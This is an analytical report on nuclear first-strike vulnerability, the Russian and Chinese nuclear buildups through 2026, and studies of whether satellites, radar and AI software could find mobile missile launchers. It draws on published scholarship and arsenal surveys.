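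If all 25 DF-31As survived, they could still have devastated up to 25 American cities. Glaser and Fetter thought that China's mobile missiles could eventually eliminate the American ability to limit damage, depending on how often China sent them into the field and whether the United States developed sensors that could reliably find them. They advised Washington to give up trying to limit damage. They expected China to have slightly more than 100 intercontinental missiles by 2030, a figure it passed years early.

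Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar, modelled hypothetical Soviet and American strikes on China in *Living with Uncertainty* (2020). He found that China's ability to retaliate was far from assured and depended on its enemies' uncertainty about whether a strike would succeed. This fits Waltz's view that doubt can deter an attack. It also suggests that Chinese leaders lived for decades with a level of risk that American strategists would have thought intolerable.

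Today's forces would make the attack modeled in 2006 much harder to carry out. That attack used 2,890 weapons, but by 2025 the United States had only about 1,700 strategic warheads deployed, with more in storage. China has also built about 320 new silos. It may not have filled them all, but an attacker who couldn't tell which were empty would have to target every one. At the 2006 rate of 3.6 weapons per target, this would take about 1,150 warheads, not counting those needed for China's mobile missiles and submarines or held back for Russia. If every silo held a missile, even a 99 percent chance of destroying each one would give only a 4 percent chance of destroying them all.

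### When the inputs are wrong

Similar arithmetic had caused alarm in the late 1970s, when many American analysts calculated that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy most American silos in a first strike. This "window of vulnerability" helped to justify the MX missile, the Trident II and eventually President Reagan's missile defence programme.

Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, compared the American estimates with Soviet documents that later became available. American intelligence had substantially overestimated the accuracy of the Soviet missiles, and the Soviet Union could not have carried out the attack. The formula was sound but the figures used in it were wrong, which was discovered only about 25 years later, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

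That mistake cost the United States a lot of money. An attacker that made the same mistake about its own missiles could lose several cities. It can test a few missiles at a time over the ocean, but it cannot rehearse the launch of 2,890 weapons against an enemy that may be moving, jamming or shooting back. A calculation can still rule out an attack if dozens of enemy missiles survive even under assumptions that favor the attacker. A government can also use it to find which of its own weapons are exposed. Even if Russia doubted some figures in the 2006 model, it could see that having nine submarines in port was a problem.

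## What Russia and China built in response

Governments rarely admit how vulnerable they think their nuclear forces are, but the weapons Russia and China have bought give some idea of what their leaders feared. Since 2006 Russia has replaced most of its Soviet missiles. China has gone from 18 missiles able to reach the continental United States to 475 launchers for such missiles, though many may be empty. Mobile launchers are useful mainly to a country that fears losing its weapons before it can fire them, and warheads that can dodge interceptors are useful to one that fears missile defences.

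Some of the Russian and Chinese programmes were under way long before anyone calculated that the United States might have nuclear primacy, so "response" is too strong a word for them. Russia laid down its first Borei missile submarine in 1996 and deployed the first Topol-M missile in 1997, and China had been trying to develop a mobile intercontinental missile since the mid-1980s.

### Russia's recovery

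Russia's nuclear forces were at their weakest between about 2000 and 2006. Oil revenue then helped pay for a recovery, which included a ten-year arms programme adopted in 2010. The programme was worth about 20 trillion roubles and covered both conventional and nuclear weapons.

Russia has fewer road-mobile missiles than it had in the 1990s. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists 198, compared with about 360 in 1997. But the old Topol carried one warhead, and the Yars, which Russia began deploying in 2010, can carry three, so a regiment of nine launchers can have 27 warheads instead of nine. This matters because the 2006 debate was partly about whether one or two regiments were out of their garrisons on a given day.

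Russian commanders seem to worry that the United States could find their mobile missile launchers. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, at least five mobile-missile divisions have a laser called Peresvet to cover their movements, possibly by blinding spy satellites. In 2023 the commander of the missile forces indicated that a new mobile missile would emphasise stealth.

The submarine force took longer to recover. The Bulava missile for the Borei class failed in about half of its early tests, and the first boat did not enter service until 2013. Russia now has eight Boreis and five older Delta IVs, each with 16 missiles, and is building four more Boreis. In 2012 the head of the navy announced that continuous patrols would resume that summer. Russia does not publish patrol numbers, so it is hard to check how fully they resumed.

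New radars gradually filled the gaps in Russia's early warning, and in 2017 the government announced continuous coverage around its borders. The last Soviet-designed early-warning satellites stopped working in 2014, and Russia did not launch a replacement until November 2015. For about a year, it had no satellites that could detect American missile launches. Russia nevertheless continued its confrontation with the West over Ukraine, the worst since the Cold War, so its leaders presumably did not expect a surprise attack. By the end of 2022, Russia had launched six new satellites.

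Russia's official claims about its new missiles warrant some caution. Since 2023 it has claimed to be about 90 percent of the way through replacing its Soviet missiles, and the war in Ukraine may have taken up factory capacity. In December 2025 the commander of the missile forces announced that crews had loaded the last Yars missile into its silo at Kozelsk, in western Russia, but satellite images from March 2026 showed that construction had not begun at two of the silos there.

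### Weapons for getting past missile defences

In March 2018 President Putin presented several new nuclear weapons to the Russian parliament and linked them to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He complained that nobody had wanted to listen to Russia before and added, "So listen now." The table shows the record of four of these weapons, drawn mostly from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

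| Weapon | What it is | Test record | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarmat | Heavy silo missile with up to ten warheads | Success in April 2022, probable failure in February 2023, failure that damaged its silo in September 2024, success in May 2026 | None on duty in March, eight years after the original target date |
| Avangard | Glider that rides up on a missile and then manoeuvres towards its target | Success in December 2018, after several earlier tests, some of them failures | 12 deployed, the first in 2019 |
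| Poseidon | Nuclear-powered torpedo of intercontinental range | Apparently aborted test in November 2022, test in October 2025 that Putin called a success | Probably not operational in March |
| Burevestnik | Nuclear-powered cruise missile | Nearly a dozen failures, then successes that Putin announced in October 2023 and October 2025, the second a flight of 14,000 km | Probable launch site still under construction in March |

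The Burevestnik has been the most dangerous to develop. Five scientists and two soldiers died in 2019 while trying to recover one from the sea.

Russia did not obviously need any of these weapons, since the United States has 44 interceptors to stop long-range missiles and Russia deploys about 1,800 long-range warheads. But the interceptors would matter more if an American first strike had already destroyed most of the Russian force. Podvig uses this reasoning on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, to explain heavy missiles such as the Sarmat. A country that expects only a handful of its missiles to survive will want each to carry many warheads and decoys.

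But Podvig also describes a Soviet review of nuclear strategy in the late 1960s that gave missile defence little importance, because fairly simple decoys could defeat it. If the Soviet experts were right, a nuclear-powered cruise missile is a needlessly elaborate solution. The Sarmat and Avangard suggest that Moscow was worried about missile defences, or wanted to be seen to have beaten them. They are weaker evidence that it feared losing its missiles on the ground, because they sit in silos whose locations the United States knows.

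### China's mobile missiles, submarines and silos

China's first solid-fuel mobile intercontinental missile, the DF-31, appeared in 2006 but could not reach the continental United States from its deployment areas. A longer-range version, the DF-31A, can reach most of the country. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China has 24 DF-31A launchers, about 28 launchers for the larger DF-41, and seven brigades of the DF-31AG, whose vehicle handles rough ground better. At the usual six to twelve launchers per brigade, the total is 94 to 136 mobile launchers. Because these missiles use solid fuel, their crews avoid the slow fuelling that the DF-5 requires.

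China has six missile submarines with 12 missiles each. The Pentagon reported that they began "near-continuous" patrols in 2021, which Kristensen and colleagues take to mean that at least one boat goes out intermittently. Satellite images from 8 March 2026 showed all six in port or at a shipyard. The newest missile, the JL-3, has a range of about 10,000 kilometres, too short to hit the continental United States from the South China Sea. A submarine would probably have to sail north to the Bohai Sea, near Beijing, to reach even the northwestern states.

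The biggest change began in March 2020, when China started building three fields of silos in its northern deserts: 120 at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 near Yulin. It is also adding 30 silos for the old liquid-fuelled DF-5 missile. The desert silos are about three kilometres apart, so an attacker would need at least one warhead for each. They are also beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles, which fits the worry about non-nuclear attack that Blair and Chen noticed among Chinese strategists in 2006.

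It is unclear how many of the new silos are in use. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100 of them. Kristensen and colleagues searched satellite images from several companies and found no sign of widespread loading, though they accept that it could have happened unseen. American intelligence reports in early 2024 described silo lids so faulty that the missiles could not launch properly, and blamed corruption. That spring, covers appeared over more than 30 silos at Yumen, apparently to hide repairs.

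China had no early warning of missile attack in the 1990s. By early 2025 it probably had five early-warning satellites, and the Pentagon believes it intends to adopt launch on warning. In a 2021 exercise, a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes, and its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of the usual evacuation. The battalion may have had conventional rather than nuclear missiles, and Kristensen and colleagues see no proof of a more aggressive policy. China might want the option of a quick launch only for a crisis.

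### The two arsenals in 2026

The table compares the two forces, using estimates from the 2026 surveys by Kristensen and his colleagues.

| | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads for use by the armed forces | About 4,400 | About 620 |
| Long-range warheads on missiles or at bomber bases | About 1,796 | Few, if any, in peacetime |
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 324 | 475, of which just over 300 may have missiles |
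| Mobile launchers among these | 198 | Between 94 and 136 |
| Missile submarines | 13 | 6 |
| Nuclear bombers | About 60 | About 20, without intercontinental range |

American official figures are similar. In March 2026 the military command that runs American nuclear forces put the Russian total at about 4,600, the first figure Washington had released in more than thirty years. Erickson (2025), a specialist on the Chinese military, reports that the Pentagon estimates China's arsenal grew from the "low 200s" around 2020 to the "low 600s" through 2024, and expects it to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030.

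The Stockholm research institute SIPRI also counts 620 Chinese warheads (Choi, 2026, *China’s nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*). But Hans Kristensen is also a SIPRI fellow (Defence Industry Europe, *SIPRI says nuclear-armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*), so its count is not independent of his. Kristensen and colleagues can match the Pentagon's total only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos, although they have not seen anyone load them.

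To reach 1,000 warheads by the end of 2030, China would have to add more than 80 a year. It probably has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for that, but a much larger arsenal would need new production. By some estimates, two reactors under construction on the coast could supply 330 kilograms of weapons plutonium a year, though China insists that they are civilian. In 2022 the Pentagon forecast that China might have 1,500 warheads by 2035, less than half the current American stockpile. It has not repeated that forecast, but Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, points out that the latest report concentrates on new information, so the omission may not mean that the Pentagon has changed its forecast.

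No treaty now limits any of these forces. New START, which held the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, expired in February 2026. (Its rules counted each bomber as one warhead, which partly explains the higher figure in the table.) Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year, but Washington refused. In April the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that Russia had promised to respect the limits as long as the United States did.

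Russia could increase its deployed force by up to 60 percent by taking warheads out of storage. It could arm its bombers within days, but adding warheads could take months for its submarines and several years for its land-based missiles. Russia has released no treaty data since September 2022, so outside estimates will become less reliable.

### How the 2006 forecasts turned out

In 2006 Lieber and Press wrote that the odds were "slim" that China would acquire a survivable deterrent within ten years. By 2015 China had about 25 mobile missiles able to reach American cities, but Wu's modelling still left China's ability to retaliate in doubt. The forecast was therefore fairly accurate for the decade it covered, although no American president could have been confident of destroying all 25 missiles.

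In the exchange of letters that Lantis and colleagues published, Lieber and Press also predicted that China would react much more vigorously than it had to the Soviet threat. They argued that China had "even stronger incentives" than Russia to respond, because putting its few missiles on alert would hardly make them safer. China has expanded its nuclear forces much faster than Russia has, but the surge came more than a decade later.

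The timing of China's nuclear buildup weakens the case that fear of a first strike drove it. China's force grew slowly in the 1990s and early 2000s, when it was most vulnerable, and grew fastest after mobile missiles had made it safer. Technical difficulty explains some of the delay, since China took about twenty years to develop its first mobile intercontinental missile. But it had been putting missiles in silos since the early 1980s, and could presumably have dug many more silos in 2006 if its leaders had been desperate.

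Sauer's forecast was worse. He expected neither country to take significant countermeasures, but China alone has since dug about 350 silos.

On Russia, Lieber and Press were too pessimistic about land-based missiles and about right on submarines. They repeated predictions that Russia might have as few as 150 intercontinental missiles by 2010, but it had roughly 300. They doubted that any new missile submarine would be ready before 2008, and the first entered service in 2013. They also warned that Russia would become more vulnerable unless it changed course quickly. It did so slowly, and the United States made no evident attempt to exploit the delay.

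### Fear, status and other motives

The nuclear policy Russia published in 2024 allows nuclear use if an enemy disrupts infrastructure that Russia needs for a nuclear response, or if Russia has reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way. It also allows nuclear use against a conventional attack that critically threatens the sovereignty or territory of Russia or Belarus. The 2020 version allowed nuclear use against a conventional attack only if the attack threatened the existence of the state. Russian leaders apparently want their arsenal to make up for a weaker army as well as to survive a first strike.

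The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also cites national prestige and a strong desire for parity with the United States as Russian motives. The desire for parity helps explain why Russia keeps so many warheads. A government that cared only about its nuclear forces surviving an attack might have built fewer missiles and spent the money on more patrols and on shelters for its bombers. Ukrainian drones destroyed seven Russian bombers in June 2025.

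Industrial interests are harder to trace, but they have mattered before. In the Soviet review that Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces describes, one faction wanted to keep large numbers of cheap missiles in weak silos and fire them first. Vladimir Chelomey, who designed those missiles, and the minister in charge of the missile industry both supported this faction. Chelomey changed sides after it lost. At least three new Russian land-based missiles are reportedly in development now, the Yars-M, the Osina-RV and the Kedr. Russia may be developing several in case one fails, or to keep its design bureaus in work.

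China's government said in a 2025 policy paper that it keeps its nuclear forces "at the minimum level required for national security", and repeated its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. It has never defined that minimum, and it has barely acknowledged the silo fields.

*China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026) argues that the minimum nuclear force China needs depends on which country its leaders regard as their main adversary. They judged the force of the 1980s sufficient against the Soviet Union, but the United States is much better at destroying nuclear forces. On this reading, China is still following its old strategy, not racing for parity. The theory also fits the timing of the buildup if Chinese leaders began to expect a serious conflict with the United States only in the late 2010s, when relations became much worse.

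In 2015 the political scientists Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel studied Chinese military writings and interviewed Chinese experts, who worried about American missile defences, surveillance and accurate conventional weapons. Cunningham and Fravel expected China to keep planning for retaliation instead of first use. China has more reason than Russia to fear missile defence. America's 44 interceptors would do little against Russia's 1,800 warheads, but they might stop most of the ten or so that could have survived an attack on China's older force.

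In later work, Cunningham and Fravel found that Chinese experts doubted anyone could control a nuclear war once it had started. Those experts were more confident that a conventional war with the United States would stay conventional. Their confidence could make a war over Taiwan look safer than it is, and a larger arsenal might increase that confidence. The American government warned in 2022 that China could use its new forces for coercion, including to protect military provocations against American allies. Kristensen and colleagues mention the opposite possibility, that leaders who trust their arsenal to survive an attack will be less likely to overreact in a crisis.

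The DF-26 is better suited to a regional war than to retaliation against American cities. This mobile missile can carry nuclear or conventional warheads about 4,000 kilometres, far enough to hit the American bases on Guam. China had 18 DF-26 launchers in 2018 and now has about 300. Most of the launchers probably have conventional missions, but China may have assigned about 100 nuclear warheads to the force. These missiles may be meant to deter an American nuclear attack in the region, or to keep the United States out of a war that China started.

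Status probably mattered in China too. Kristensen and colleagues list prestige and the wish to be a world-class military power among the likely reasons for the silos, along with protection against a first strike and against missile defences. They doubt that any one reason explains the decision, and the evidence for ranking the reasons is thin.

### What the weapons cannot reveal

During the Cold War, American analysts assumed that Soviet planners thought as they did, and inferred from the many warheads on Soviet silo missiles that Moscow meant to destroy American silos. On the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, Podvig argues that this was a mistake. In July 1969 the Soviet leadership had chosen a strategy of retaliating after an attack, and putting many warheads on each missile made sense because few missiles would survive. He finds no evidence that the Soviet Union ever contemplated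 a strike on the silos.

Analysts could make the same kind of mistake about China's silos. China could plan to fire the missiles on warning of an attack, use the silos to absorb an attacker's warheads while its mobile launchers survive, or leave many of the silos empty. These plans would look much the same from space. American forecasts of the arsenal's size have also been wrong before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, about twice what the Pentagon later reported.

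How a country keeps its weapons from day to day may be better evidence of its fears than how many it builds. China still stores nearly all its warheads away from its missiles. President Xi has also purged the leaders of the missile force, which makes him even less likely to give it warheads in peacetime. A government that expected a surprise attack would not accept these risks. Chinese leaders seem to be counting on a period of tension before any attack, which Kristensen and colleagues also think likely. Russia keeps its missiles on high alert, which suggests that it worries more about a surprise attack.

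The spending shows that both governments thought being able to retaliate was worth a great deal of money, but it is not evidence that their forces restrained the United States. Even before the buildup, the United States had not tried to dictate China's borders or government.

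## Engineering studies: can mobile missile launchers be found?

Russia has 198 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles, and China has roughly 100. Accurate warheads can now destroy most silos, so mobile launchers and submarines at sea are most of what either country could count on after an American first strike. In the attack that Lieber and Press modelled in 2006, the Russian launchers were in their garrisons. If some had been on the roads, the United States would have had to find them, and several studies have tried to estimate how hard that would be.

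### What an attacker has to do

A launcher in its garrison is a fixed target, and satellites have photographed the garrisons for years. It is harder to target once it leaves. An attacker then has to detect the vehicle, identify it as a missile launcher, and track it among other traffic or find it again whenever it disappears. A weapon also has to arrive before the launcher has moved too far. A disarming strike requires doing this for every launcher at the same time.

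Suppose 100 launchers are in the field and the attacker knows where each one is 99 percent of the time. If the chances of losing track of each launcher are independent, the attacker will know all 100 positions at once only 37 percent of the time. In practice they are not independent, which could help either side. A cloud bank might hide dozens of launchers at once, and stolen deployment plans could expose them all.

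The Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021) describes the attacker's knowledge as a set of probabilities about where each launcher is. A sighting narrows the possibilities to one place. A clear view of an empty road also helps, because it rules that road out. Between observations the possibilities multiply again, and the crews will try to speed this up. The search would have to continue for days or weeks before an attack, in all weather, because some launchers would be in hiding on the day of the attack.

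### How far a launcher can get

A launcher driving at 60 km/h can get 15 kilometres away in 15 minutes. If the attacker does not know which way it went, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 700 square kilometres (π × 15²), roughly the size of Singapore.

A heavy launcher mostly has to stay on roads, so the search area is much smaller than the full circle. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li 2007) used a Chinese average of 0.17 kilometres of standard road per square kilometre. At that density, the circle contains about 120 kilometres of road. Li assumed that a 100-kiloton warhead would destroy a launcher up to 2.9 kilometres away, so each warhead covers almost 6 kilometres of road, and 21 warheads could cover all of it. If the roads were so dense that the attacker had to cover the whole circle, it would need about 43.

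The table applies the same figures to longer gaps between the last sighting and the moment the warheads land.

| Time since last sighting | Greatest distance | Possible area | Roads in that area | Warheads needed to cover the roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 km | 79 km² | 13 km | 3 |
| 15 minutes | 15 km | 707 km² | 120 km | 21 |
| 30 minutes | 30 km | 2,827 km² | 481 km | 84 |
| 60 minutes | 60 km | 11,310 km² | 1,923 km | 335 |

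Doubling the gap quadruples the area, and the gap includes the warhead's flight time. Li allowed 14 minutes for a missile fired from a submarine 4,000 kilometres away, so even an attacker who could see the mobile launcher at the moment of firing would face roughly the area in the second row. If the last sighting was 15 minutes before firing, the third row applies.

Li used this method to test whether China's DF-31 missiles could survive just by moving. He assumed that China had 20 of them and that the United States knew where each one was when it launched its attack. At 20 km/h, the limit on the poorest standard roads in uneven country, the attacker would need two to four warheads per launcher. At 40 km/h it would need 8 to 16, and at 90 km/h, which would be hard for such a heavy vehicle, 40 to 80. Even at 80 per launcher, attacking the whole force would take 1,600 warheads, and American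 submarines then carried 1,632 of the type Li had in mind. He concluded that movement alone would not save the missiles and that they also had to hide.

China's larger force has changed the result. By the same method, attacking 94 to 136 mobile launchers moving at 40 km/h would take about 750 to 2,200 warheads. The United States has deployed about 1,700 strategic warheads and would need many of them for China's silos. This helps China only if the launchers have left their garrisons.

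### What the sensors can see

Optical satellites take the clearest pictures. The American company Planet has 21 SkySats, which together photograph a given place about six times a day and can show details half a metre across. But optical satellites need daylight and a fairly clear sky. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) report in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that these coincide over land only about 30 percent of the time. They checked a year of hourly weather records for four American submarine and bomber bases and found only 64 hours when a satellite could have seen all four. They concluded that even continuous optical coverage should not pose a significant threat to nuclear forces.

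Radar works at night and through cloud. A satellite can combine radar echoes collected along its path into an image of the ground, which is good for finding parked vehicles. Radar can also detect moving vehicles, because movement slightly changes the frequency of the echo. This is called ground moving target indication (GMTI). When a launcher stops, it disappears from the GMTI display, and the operator has to switch to imaging. Images sharp enough to identify a truck cover much less ground. American aircraft have carried both kinds of radar since 1991, but they cannot fly over Russia or China in peacetime, and air defences could shoot them down in a war.

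Signals intelligence satellites detect radio transmissions, and several together can locate the transmitter. They might find a launcher hidden from cameras, but only if its crew or the vehicles travelling with it used the radio. Crews can use land lines instead, or send very short transmissions. Ground sensors beside a road could detect the noise or vibration of a heavy vehicle in any weather, but someone would have to plant them deep inside Russia or China, and each would cover only one stretch of road.

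No single type of sensor can follow a launcher all the time. At night under thick cloud, tracking would depend mainly on radar, so most of the engineering studies concentrate on radar satellites.

### Sorting launchers from trucks

These sensors collect far more data than human analysts can examine in time. *AI and ISR*, a forum essay on intelligence and surveillance, argues that this once helped keep launchers safe, and that machine learning is removing the protection. Software can search images and flag the few that might contain a launcher. Since 2017 the American military's Project Maven has used algorithms to pick out targets in drone video. The Pentagon has also funded research on spotting preparations for missile launches in North Korea and elsewhere.

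Software can also predict where a vehicle will go. Discoverer II, an American radar satellite programme that Congress ended in 2000, was meant to estimate a launcher's position from its speed and the road it was on. When the launcher passed a junction, the system would make a separate estimate for each branch. A system that had learned a unit's habits could estimate which branch was most likely. This would work best against crews who always used the same few routes.

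Bracken (2020), in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, expects the biggest gains to come from combining sources, and does not think any one of them would be enough. He lists satellites, drones, mobile phones, security cameras, hacked computers and human agents, with AI directing the search and linking the results to weapons. This is a good reply to studies that look only at radar, since a driver's phone might reveal a launcher parked under trees. But Siberian forests have few cameras, and an army can take away its drivers' phones. The programmes are also secret, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much they have achieved.

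False alarms are a problem for any such system, because launchers are rare and trucks are common. Suppose a country has 100 launchers on its roads and a million trucks of similar size. The attacker's software correctly flags 95 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags one truck in a thousand. It will flag 95 launchers and 1,000 trucks, so about nine out of ten alarms will be false. It will also miss five launchers. If those were Russian Yars launchers with three warheads each, they could fire 15 warheads in return.

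A second look would help. If its errors were independent of the first look's errors, only one ordinary truck would be flagged both times, along with about 90 launchers. But a truck that looks like a launcher in one picture will probably look like one in the next, and a good decoy should be mistaken for one every time. An attacker who requires two sightings would also miss about ten real launchers instead of five.

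Fetter and Sankaran give a more extreme example, in which software that mistakes only 0.01 percent of other vehicles for launchers produces about 100 false targets for every real one. That implies a million other vehicles for each launcher. This ratio seems too high if the software only has to reject heavy trucks, but it could be realistic for a small arsenal in a country with a lot of traffic.

Fetter and Sankaran also describe an experimental target-recognition program that the US Air Force tested. It was trained to find a single missile seen from a slanting angle. When tested on several missiles seen from almost overhead, it was right about 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent success. That was in 2021. AI has improved enormously since then, despite a 2020 warning they cite that progress in deep learning was becoming unsustainable because it needed so much computing power. Today's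 systems would probably handle a change of angle much better. It is less clear how they would handle tricks missing from their training data, and Russia and China have good reason not to show all of theirs in peacetime.

### How many radar satellites?

In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 large radar satellites. Fetter and Sankaran report that building it and operating it for 20 years would have cost between $66 billion and $95 billion. Under the most optimistic assumptions, it could have watched fairly fast vehicles in a given area between 40 and 67 percent of the time. Taking pictures with one-metre detail 75 percent of the time would have required 88 satellites, and each extra satellite would have cost about $1 billion.

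Li also studied a system of 21 satellites, but with more generous assumptions. He assumed almost continuous coverage, with each satellite watching a given place for about 13 minutes before the next took over. Even so, he thought ordinary surroundings would often hide a launcher. The radar would have less than a one-in-four chance of seeing it on a road beside three-storey buildings, and almost no chance on a road with trees on both sides. A launcher would also disappear from the display for up to 100 seconds while driving across the radar's line of sight. If that happened at a busy junction, the operator might not know which vehicle to follow afterwards.

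China could make the launchers harder to see by fitting flat-sided metal covers that reflect radar waves away from the satellite. Li assumed that a bare launcher reflects as much as a 10-square-metre target. If a cover reduced this to 0.2 square metres, the United States would need 200 satellites instead of 21 for the same coverage. In theory a cover could reduce it to 0.01 square metres, which would require more than 2,000 satellites. The planners of Discoverer II had hoped to pay about $100 million per satellite. Even at that price, the 179 extra satellites in the first case would cost about $18 billion, while covers for 100 trucks would surely cost a tiny fraction of that.

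In their 2017 article on new counterforce technology, Lieber and Press were more optimistic about finding launchers, but they looked at North Korea, which is about one-eightieth the size of China and much easier to watch. The Stanton Foundation's grant proposal criticises them for playing down gaps in coverage that last tens of minutes. The paths of satellites are predictable, so a crew can wait under cover, drive tens of kilometres during a gap, and hide again before the next satellite arrives. The launcher then stays lost for as long as it can hide. A system that watches a road 90 percent of the time might therefore fail completely against a crew that drives only during the other 10 percent.

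In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, MacDonald simulated many arrangements of radar satellites and modeled how an attacker would use warheads to cover the remaining uncertainty about the launchers' locations. He found that tracking would take 50 or more satellites, depending on conditions, and cost a few hundred billion dollars in total. He also found that the system would be vulnerable to countermeasures that were cheap or already in use, and he thought it unlikely to make mobile missiles much less survivable. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), he went further and argued that changes in how crews operate were enough to protect the missiles for now. He thought other scholars had underestimated the difficulty of tracking because they implicitly assumed that crews would operate badly.

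That assumption may sometimes be correct. Russian and Chinese crews have to practise, keep in touch with their commanders and maintain their vehicles, and they will make mistakes. MacDonald's work is good evidence that a competent force can hide from radar satellites, but there is little public evidence on whether the Russian and Chinese forces are that competent.

### Deception

In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile carried inside a vehicle that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry and would have weighed about as much as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran think that even with the sharpest satellite pictures, no one could have told it apart from the hundreds of thousands of lorries on Soviet roads. Disguising a launcher as something common can work better than building decoys, because every ordinary lorry then serves as a free decoy.

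Cheaper methods include netting, dummy launchers and jammers that drown out a radar's echoes. Jamming reveals that something in the area is worth hiding, so a country would need to jam many places at once. Russia and China could also attack the satellites. That was a serious threat to a system of 21 large satellites, but it is a weaker one against hundreds of small ones that the United States could quickly replace. An attack would also be an act of war, so it is a poor way to hide launchers in peacetime.

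RAND researcher Edward Geist argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* that AI may help the hiding side more than the searching side. Fetter and Sankaran give an example that supports him. Generative AI could produce many fake radio transmissions that are hard to tell from real ones, and a country could cheaply set up hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one. Software that learns to recognise launchers can also help an opponent design things that fool it. Researchers have shown that an image altered to deceive one recognition system often deceives others, even when the person altering it knows nothing about how those other systems work.

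The hiding side also needs only a few of its deceptions to work. But a government cannot see its enemy's surveillance data, so it may never know whether its deceptions are working. If it feared they were failing, it might build more missiles or put its forces on higher alert, even if its launchers were safe.

### What happened in past searches

Long and Green (2015) explain in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that American intelligence was already locating Soviet airfields in the 1950s, although many American strategists thought it could not. It had questioned more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union after the Second World War, and from 1960 its satellites photographed the whole country. That year the analyst Andrew Marshall complained that his RAND colleagues looked like "babes in the woods" when they told air force officers that nobody knew where the Soviet bases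 were.

Long and Green think later experts made a similar mistake about mobile missiles. They argue that the United States invested heavily in tracking Soviet launchers, especially through signals intelligence, and had important successes that few outsiders appreciated. They say the same about submarines. But they take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any particular time.

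The search for Iraq's mobile Scud launchers in 1991 went much worse. American and allied aircraft looked for them for weeks, mostly over open desert, and the US Air Force's official survey of the war found no indisputable proof that they had destroyed any. The Scud missiles also broke up as they fell, which confused the Patriot missile defence system, and Fetter and Sankaran report that the system needed eleven software changes before it could handle this. Nobody would have time to make such changes in a nuclear war. Sensors are far better now than in 1991, so the failed search is only weak evidence about what the United States could find today.

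Long and Green's history is a reason to be careful with the engineering studies, which have to rely on public information. A crew can do little to counter enemy listening methods it doesn't know about, while radar satellites are easier to counter because anyone can track their orbits. If the United States ever learns to follow Russian or Chinese launchers, it may well do so through a source that none of these studies considered.

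### American programmes in 2026

The United States is now building the kind of satellites that Congress once thought too expensive. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, launched the first of a new fleet in 2024 and has put nearly 200 in orbit, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NRO’s Proliferated Satellite Constellation Outperforming Expectations*. It has used prototypes to track moving ground targets, and Defense Daily's *More Satellites Allowing NRO To Transition From Demonstrations To Operations* reports that the agency is ready to start doing so in operations. The Space Force has set up its first operational unit for tracking moving targets from space (Aviation Week's *USSF Preps First Space Surveillance Squadron Before New MTI Launches*).

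A Space Force spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2025) that the first satellites dedicated to tracking ground targets will not launch until 2028. Their number is secret. GovExec (2025) reports that American forces in the Indo-Pacific will get the capability first, which suggests that China is the main concern. The Space Force asked for more than $1 billion for research and development for fiscal 2026. Defense Daily's *Space GMTI Partially Moves To Procurement Funding Account* reports that congressional appropriators cut this to $719 million and moved about $190 million into procurement. This funding is well under 1 percent of MacDonald's estimate, though the National Reconnaissance Office may be spending much more in secret.

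A separate programme will track aircraft. The Space Force expects to have its first satellites by 2028 (Space Systems Command's *U.S. Space Force Accelerates Fielding Space Based Airborne Target Indicator Program*), and it recently awarded three more contracts worth $615 million in total (Aviation Week's *Pentagon Awards More Space-Based Airborne Target Tracking Contracts*). The system will use AI to process the data on the ground (Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Space Force expands space-based airborne tracking program*). But aircraft move much faster than trucks and cannot stop and hide under trees, so tracking them would not prove that the United States could track missile launchers.

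The nearly 200 satellites can't be compared directly with the 50 in MacDonald's thesis, because they carry a mix of equipment, including communications payloads, and a small radar covers much less ground than a large one. The ground-tracking satellites partly replace radar aircraft that the Air Force has retired, so their main job is probably to support conventional forces. Russia and China will still have to assume that these satellites could be used against nuclear launchers.

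### Do cheaper launches change the result?

MacDonald's estimate works out at several billion dollars per satellite, of which launch is a small part. If each satellite weighs 10 tonnes, launching 50 of them on the Space Shuttle would have cost about $33 billion at the prices per kilogram given by Fetter and Sankaran. It would cost about $750 million on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, and perhaps $250 million on its new Starship if reuse lowers the price as far as Fetter and Sankaran think it might. Most of the saving came with the Falcon rockets, which were already flying when MacDonald wrote. A further fall in launch prices would hardly affect a total of a few hundred billion dollars.

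Cheaper satellites would make more difference. The Finnish company ICEYE builds radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each, compared with about $1 billion for those in the Congressional Budget Office's study. But each can survey about a hundredth as much ground, so matching one large satellite would take about 100 of them and cost $500 million to $1 billion, which removes most of the saving. The 100 small satellites would still pass over a given road much more often than one large one.

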